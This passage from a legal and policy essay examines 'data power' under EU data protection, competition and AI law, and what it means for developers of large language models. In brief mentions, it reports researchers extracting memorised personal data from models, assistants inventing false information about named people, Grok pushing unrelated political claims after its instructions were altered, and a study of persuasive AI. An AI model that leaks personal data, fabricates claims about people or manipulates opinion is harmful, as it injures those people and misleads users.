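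Her reservation was that the GDPR still centres on the individual. Fines have grown. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion, a record at the time, and in May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million. But €1.2 billion was only about 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year. Both cases were mainly about sending Europeans' data to other countries, the United States in Meta's case and China in TikTok's, so they did little to limit how much the companies could learn about people in Europe.

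A smaller fine, of €390 million, had more to do with data power. The Irish authority imposed it on Meta in January 2023 for treating personalised advertising as part of its contract with users instead of asking for their consent. The complaints had been filed more than four years earlier, on the day the GDPR took effect, and the Irish authority had accepted Meta's reasoning until the EDPB overruled it. The case shows that data protection law can reach a company's core business, but that this can take years.

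The German competition authority had meanwhile been using competition law against the same business. In February 2019 it ordered Facebook to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites without their voluntary consent. *Consumer Protection* (2021) recounts that the authority found users had not voluntarily consented under the GDPR, and that it treated the violation as an abuse of Facebook's dominant position.

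*Family ties* (Costa-Cabral and Lynskey, 2017) had laid the theoretical groundwork for this kind of case. It argued that data protection constrains competition law both externally and internally. The external constraint arises because competition authorities must respect fundamental rights, which can shape or even prevent the application of competition law. An earlier working paper, *The internal and external constraints of data protection on competition law*, explains that the internal constraint arises because competition authorities must judge what counts as "normal competition", which data protection law can help them do.

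The Court of Justice accepted something close to the internal constraint in July 2023, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. It held that a competition authority may consider whether a dominant company has complied with the GDPR, if it cooperates with the data protection authorities. It also held that dominance is an important factor in deciding whether users consented freely, though it does not automatically make consent invalid. Users must be able to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need and still have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

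This goes some way towards a special responsibility, since a dominant company will find it harder to prove valid consent than a small rival with the same pop-up window. But the Court was interpreting the ordinary rule on consent, and the extra scrutiny depends on market power. A company that held a great deal of data but was not dominant would avoid that scrutiny, although its users' consent could still be invalid if they were under pressure for other reasons.

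Meta took up the Court's remark about a fee. From November 2023, European users of Facebook and Instagram could either consent to personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription. In an April 2024 opinion on this "consent or pay" model, the EDPB concluded that in most cases large online platforms will not obtain valid consent if they offer only those two choices. It said they should consider also offering a free version with less intrusive advertising.

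The EDPB considers the number of users, the company's market position and the scale of its data processing, among other things, when deciding what counts as a large platform. These criteria are closer to data power than dominance alone is. But the opinion only interprets consent, and it doesn't stop a platform from gathering as much data as users will freely agree to share.

### Public utilities, break-up and shared data

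More drastic remedies are to break up companies with data power or to regulate them as public utilities, which are businesses that supply an everyday necessity. In 2014 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider separating search engines from other commercial services. The Commission did not take up the idea, and one commissioner, Günther Oettinger, called break-ups and expropriation instruments of a planned economy. There was a precedent, since the EU had split up energy companies a few years before. But Lynskey notes that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft are in quite different businesses, and that a government would have to specify the problem a break-up was meant to solve.

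A milder version would leave the companies intact and make them share their data with competitors. This makes sense only if competitors need the data. The economists David Evans and Richard Schmalensee call that assumption "naïve armchair economics". Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that the knowledge a company has built up is what counts, and that the quantity of data is never decisive.

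Lynskey treats the question as empirical and unsettled, but she is sceptical of these denials. She points out that Google and Facebook guard their data closely, keep acquiring more, and did not let users pay with money instead. This is good evidence that the companies value data, but not that a competitor needs the same data. Varian had an obvious interest in the answer, but his distinction is sensible. A newcomer might make up for having less data by using better methods, though whether it can will vary by service.

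Timing is another difficulty. Regulators may not know enough to act early, but by the time they do, the company may be too entrenched. At any stage, opponents of regulation can also argue for delay on the grounds that a new competitor will soon displace the company.

Lynskey's main worry about data sharing is that it may harm the people the data is about. Copies would go to companies they have never dealt with, so a remedy for Google's power over its competitors could leave users with less privacy.

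The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law that imposes special rules on very large platforms, is an attempt to get round this. It requires designated search engines to give competitors access, on fair terms, to data on what people search for and click on, but any personal data must first be anonymised. Google's advantage is likely to be greatest for rare searches, because competitors see so few of them, but these searches are also the most likely to identify someone. If Google removes them to protect users, competitors get less of the data they lack.

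### Mergers and combined data

The third proposal in the 2019 article is to stop companies from gaining data power by buying other companies or making deals for their data. Lynskey calls this perhaps the least radical way to limit these companies' power, and her main example is Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014.

The American and EU authorities both approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. The European Commission decided that even if Facebook used WhatsApp's data to improve its advertising, competing advertisers would still have plenty of data available elsewhere. It recognised that companies can compete on privacy but found that Facebook and WhatsApp did not. The legal scholars Maurice Stucke and Allen Grunes disagreed. Most WhatsApp users already had Facebook accounts and could have used Facebook's own messaging service, so some may have chosen WhatsApp because it collected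 less data.

The Commission didn't ask whether combining the data would harm users, and said that such concerns belonged to data protection law. It may also have thought the question unimportant, because Facebook had said that it couldn't reliably match accounts on the two services automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would start linking users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that Facebook had, at least negligently, given it incorrect or misleading information, and fined it €110 million in 2017. The fine was well under 1% of the purchase price, and the merger approval stood.

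Lynskey proposes a separate review of a merger's effects on privacy and data protection, alongside the competition review. She models this on the treatment of media mergers. EU merger law allows a member state to block or restrict a deal to protect certain public interests, including media plurality, even if the Commission has no objection on competition grounds. The EU Charter protects privacy and personal data as well as media plurality, so Lynskey argues that they deserve the same treatment.

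The analogy is good but limited. EU merger law doesn't name data protection among those interests, so a member state that wanted to rely on it would first have to persuade the Commission to recognise it as one. It is also unclear how much data is too much. And several countries might review the same deal and reach different conclusions, which would be awkward for a service that operates across the EU.

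Maureen Ohlhausen and Alexander Okuliar raise a different objection, that companies prevented from merging could agree to share data instead. Lynskey acknowledges that agreements can have the same effect, and cites one under which a London hospital trust gave DeepMind, a company owned by Google's parent, the data of 1.6 million patients without their consent. The objection is a reason to cover agreements as well as mergers, as her proposal does.

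No general review of this kind exists. When Google bought the fitness-tracker company Fitbit, the Commission approved the deal in December 2020 on condition that Google kept Europeans' Fitbit health data out of its advertising for ten years. This condition limited how Google could combine data, but the Commission imposed it to protect competition. The Digital Markets Act now requires the largest platforms to tell the Commission about planned purchases of digital or data-collecting businesses, but gives the Commission no new power to block them.

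Article 5(2) of the Act deals more directly with combining data. The Commission designates companies as "gatekeepers", chiefly because of their size, number of users and lasting position in the market. Without a user's consent, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main platform services with data from its other services or from outside companies. It also needs consent to use data from one service in another that it provides separately, or to sign users in to other services in order to combine their data. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year.

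This rule resembles a special responsibility more than any other measure adopted since 2019. It is a standing duty that applies only to a few very powerful companies, and it forbids them to do things that a smaller company might justify under the GDPR without consent, for example by relying on legitimate interests. It covers both Facebook and WhatsApp, so it applies to combinations that merger control allowed. It differs from what Lynskey had in mind because designation doesn't depend on the variety of data a company holds, and the Act's main aims are fair and open markets.

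The duty also no longer applies when the user consents, so much depends on how a gatekeeper asks. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under Article 5(2) because Meta had originally made users choose between consenting and paying, without offering an equivalent service that used less personal data.

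## What does data power mean for the makers of large AI models?

Lynskey wrote her 2019 article in 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its one example involving an AI company is DeepMind, which received patients' records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, for an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury. The app used a standard health service formula, so the example is not about training a model. Lynskey objected to the lack of consent, and also that DeepMind had not committed to keeping the records apart from its parent company's data. In 2017 the UK's data protection authority found that the trust had broken the law, and in 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google.

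Applying Lynskey's concept of data power to language models goes beyond what she argued in 2019. The Martens Centre (2025), a centre-right think tank, has cited the article in a policy brief on the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

### Two developers

Suppose a twenty-person laboratory trains a language model on public web text and sells access to other businesses. A much larger firm trains a similar model but also runs a social network, a search engine or an assistant with about a billion users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users.

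Lynskey's criteria are the volume and variety of a company's data and the reach of its operations. The small laboratory looks powerful on volume alone, because a large copy of the web mentions many millions of people. It would easily pass the European Law Institute's provisional threshold of 100,000. Its data also has some variety, since the text includes forum posts, news and CVs.

But other developers can copy most of the same text, and the laboratory usually can't tell that a forum post and a restaurant review came from the same person. It also learns nothing new about these people unless it copies the web again. Lynskey defined data power as control over data *flows*, and flow distinguishes the two developers better than volume does. The large firm sees the same people every day, often under the same account, and much of what it sees is unavailable to anyone else.

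### Training data, conversations and answers

Training data give a developer little power to profile, since a model mostly learns patterns that hold across many people. But it can also memorise details about individuals. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, cites studies in which researchers extracted training data, including personal contact details, from a range of models. She worries even more that models will make up false information about people. An assistant asked about a named person can produce something like the "structured overview" in *Google Spain*, but with some parts invented. This can seriously harm the person, but it gives the developer no special knowledge of them, because any user can ask the same question.

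Conversations are far more useful for profiling than search queries. Someone searching for a divorce lawyer may not reveal why, but she may tell an assistant the whole story, along with her symptoms and her debts. This complicates Lynskey's account of variety, which she illustrated by counting how many popular apps a company owned. An assistant can collect information about health, work and family through one text box, so a company with no social network or search engine could have data power.

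Some companies already use these conversations for other purposes. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's chats with its AI to personalise advertising, though not initially in the EU or the UK. Pesch infers from Meta's objection form that Meta also trains its models on the chats unless the user objects. Meta says it doesn't train on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so one friend can give Meta what another wrote.

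The power to influence opinion comes mainly from a model's answers. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Whoever made the change needed no data about the users, just as Epstein and Robertson needed none to reorder search results.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. They found that training and instructing a model to be persuasive made more difference than tailoring its arguments to the individual. An assistant that someone has used for years might be able to do more with personal data than a model in a short experiment. But on present evidence, an assistant's influence depends mostly on how many people use it and who controls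 it, so "data power" describes profiling better than it describes influence.

### Do computing power and talent matter more?

OpenAI and Anthropic built some of the strongest AI models without first owning a social network or a search engine. Meta owns two of the world's largest social networks but has not led the field. In 2025 it paid about $14 billion for roughly half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive. Meta evidently thought it lacked people and well-prepared data, despite its large store of raw data.

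Synthetic data, which computers generate, may further weaken the advantage of collected data. Lynskey and the competition scholar Michal Gal argue in *Synthetic Data* (2023) that existing laws need reform because synthetic data intensify some of the problems that collected data already cause. They expect effects on competition, privacy and data quality. A summary of their work by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *Synthetic data real world legal issues*, describes an AI that generated a complete dataset of games by playing against itself. It used no records of human games and found strategies that no human player had used. Generating data can also be cheaper than collecting them, because people often have to clean and label collected data by hand.

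The advantage of having collected data should shrink most where a computer can check the result, as in games, mathematics and programming. It is likely to last longer where a model has to learn how people speak and behave. Meta told a German court that it needed its users' data to adapt its AI to regional customs. Developers also generate much of their synthetic data with models trained on collected data, so a newcomer may still depend on data that someone else collected.

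Synthetic data are a poor substitute for real data in profiling, because profiling someone requires data about that person. A million invented medical histories may help a developer build a better diagnostic model, but they can't reveal whether a particular woman in Lyon is pregnant.

The argument from computing power and talent is therefore a strong explanation of who can build the best model, but a weaker objection to Lynskey, because her main concern is power over individuals. A company with vast data centres but no users knows little about anyone. If it also has users, its computing power lets it learn more from their data, because a good model can draw conclusions from years of messages that no human analyst would have time to read.

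### xAI, X and the merger remedy

In March 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI had bought his social network, X, to "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" (both are now part of SpaceX). Facebook played down the possibility of matching its data with WhatsApp's when it bought the company, but Musk listed data first. The deal therefore looks well suited to the separate privacy review of mergers that Lynskey proposed.

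A review limited to mergers would probably have missed the deal between X and xAI. EU merger law applies when control of a company changes, and Musk controlled both companies before and after the deal. The data had also already moved, because X had been using its users' posts to train Grok by default. Pesch recounts that most users learned this from a viral post. In August 2024, seven months before the merger, the Irish data protection authority went to court over the practice, and X agreed to stop using posts by Europeans that it had collected between May and August of that year.

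Lynskey's proposal also covers agreements to share data, and that part could have applied from the beginning. Reviewers would still have had to decide how much power xAI gained from posts that were mostly public. After *Rotaru*, the posts' being public would not settle that question. But Pesch thinks it plausible that most, if not all, major language models have been trained on public data from X. If so, the posts gave xAI little that its competitors lacked. Competitors had more difficulty obtaining a continuing supply of new posts, records of what users read, and a ready audience like the one X gave Grok.

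### How the GDPR applies to training

In December 2024 the EDPB adopted an opinion on AI models, which the Irish authority had requested that September. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting those data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Otherwise the GDPR can apply to the model itself as well as to the training. If the training was unlawful, an authority may order the developer to delete the model.

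The Board also accepted that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. They must have a lawful and specific purpose, need the personal data to achieve it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it. Like the Court of Justice in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Board warned that large-scale, indiscriminate collection could make people feel watched. This supports Lynskey's claim that volume matters in law, but it may count against the small laboratory more than against the platform. The platform can tell its users in advance what it plans to do, while most people whose old blog posts end up in a training set have never heard of the laboratory.

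In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on adult European users' public posts and their interactions with its AI. A consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order against the use of the posts, but the court refused on 23 May. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling in Consumer Advice Center NRW eV*, the court found on a preliminary assessment that Meta had a legitimate purpose and needed large volumes of data, and that, given its safeguards, its interests outweighed those of users. The safeguards included a right to object and the removal of some identifying details.

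The posts were bound to contain sensitive data, for example about people's health or religion. The law firm Freshfields (2025) reports that, in the court's view, applying the GDPR's restrictions on such data too broadly would undermine the aims of the AI Act.

The association also argued that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set violated Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, which limits when gatekeepers can combine data without consent. The court held that "combining" means deliberately linking data about the same person from different services, as in a user profile. Meta was putting partly de-identified fragments into an unsorted collection. The court added that the rule lets each user consent to the combination, which makes more sense if the rule concerns that user's profile.

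This interpretation addresses the profiling that worries Lynskey, but not the advantage a company gains by pooling data from several services. The court acknowledged that the Act also aims to stop gatekeepers from exploiting that advantage, and that some German scholars would apply the rule to AI training, but it thought the wording did not go that far. It left open whether training an assistant on Facebook posts could violate the neighbouring rule about using one service's data in another, because the association had not relied on that rule.

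Pesch thinks the judges gave too much weight to unsworn statements by a Meta manager and to a one-page press release that the Irish authority had issued the night before the hearing. In the release, the authority said Meta had made significant improvements but cited no provision of the GDPR. The judgment is final only for the urgent proceedings, in which the court could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. It is weak authority for the view that the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act permits such training in general.

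### The proposed Article 88c

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that the article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI, subject to conditions. Article 88c is still a proposal, but a separate amendment to the AI Act from the same package has been in force since July 2026 and postponed some of that Act's deadlines.

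In an April 2026 draft, the member states opposed Article 88c, Agence Europe (2026) reported, although the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had supported it in February on condition that it included safeguards. But on 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating position that included a version of the article.

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that a company would still have to weigh its interests against people's rights. People would have a right to object whatever legal basis the company used. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only if they had got there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

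Max Schrems's campaign group, noyb, says in *AI* that companies' interests would automatically prevail and calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Cornelißen's reading is more convincing, because the new article refers to a legal basis that includes the balancing test. noyb also says that Germany supported the Council's position, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. noyb makes a stronger point when it says that the article's own safeguards add little, since the GDPR's existing right to object would apply anyway. That right is also weaker than the unconditional one in the Commission's proposal, because a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds.

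Supporters emphasise cost and competitiveness. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne as saying that the Council's changes as a whole would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv had called the Council's earlier retreat from simplification a step in the wrong direction.

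Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin. Its draft report would strengthen privacy protections, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. In November 2026, a broad coalition urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

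Article 88c would apply the same rule to developers of every size, but Schrems argues that it would mainly benefit those that have already collected huge amounts of personal data. He is right that they would gain more from it. A small laboratory and a platform could both train on the public web with less legal risk, but the platform could also rely on the article to train on years of data that only it holds.

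However, requiring consent might favour the platform even more. Meta can ask every Facebook user for consent, while the laboratory has no practical way to contact the millions of people mentioned on the web. So dropping Article 88c would not necessarily help small developers. They would benefit more from a law that allowed training on public text but demanded more of companies that reuse their own users' data. Article 5(2) could impose some of these demands on gatekeepers if the Court of Justice reads it more broadly than the Cologne court did. The Council has asked only for a Commission report on whether the burdens on small and medium-sized firms are proportionate.

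### The AI Act's "systemic risk" tier

The AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Amendments backed by a European Parliament committee in 2026 left this threshold unchanged, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*.

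A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of word fragments in the training data. If the small laboratory trained a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments, it would use about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The total depends on the volume of data but not its content, so a trillion fragments of private messages add as much as a trillion fragments of chemistry papers.

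The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking account of its reach among other things. It presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Reach is closer to Lynskey's criteria, but it doesn't measure what the developer knows about people. A laboratory with no public product could fall into the top tier because of its computing power, and a social network that profiles hundreds of millions of people could stay outside it because its models are smaller.

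Developers in the top tier must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess, so the rules for this tier do address the power to influence opinion. They do much less to limit profiling. A developer could meet all these duties and still keep years of its users' conversations, as long as it complied with the GDPR.
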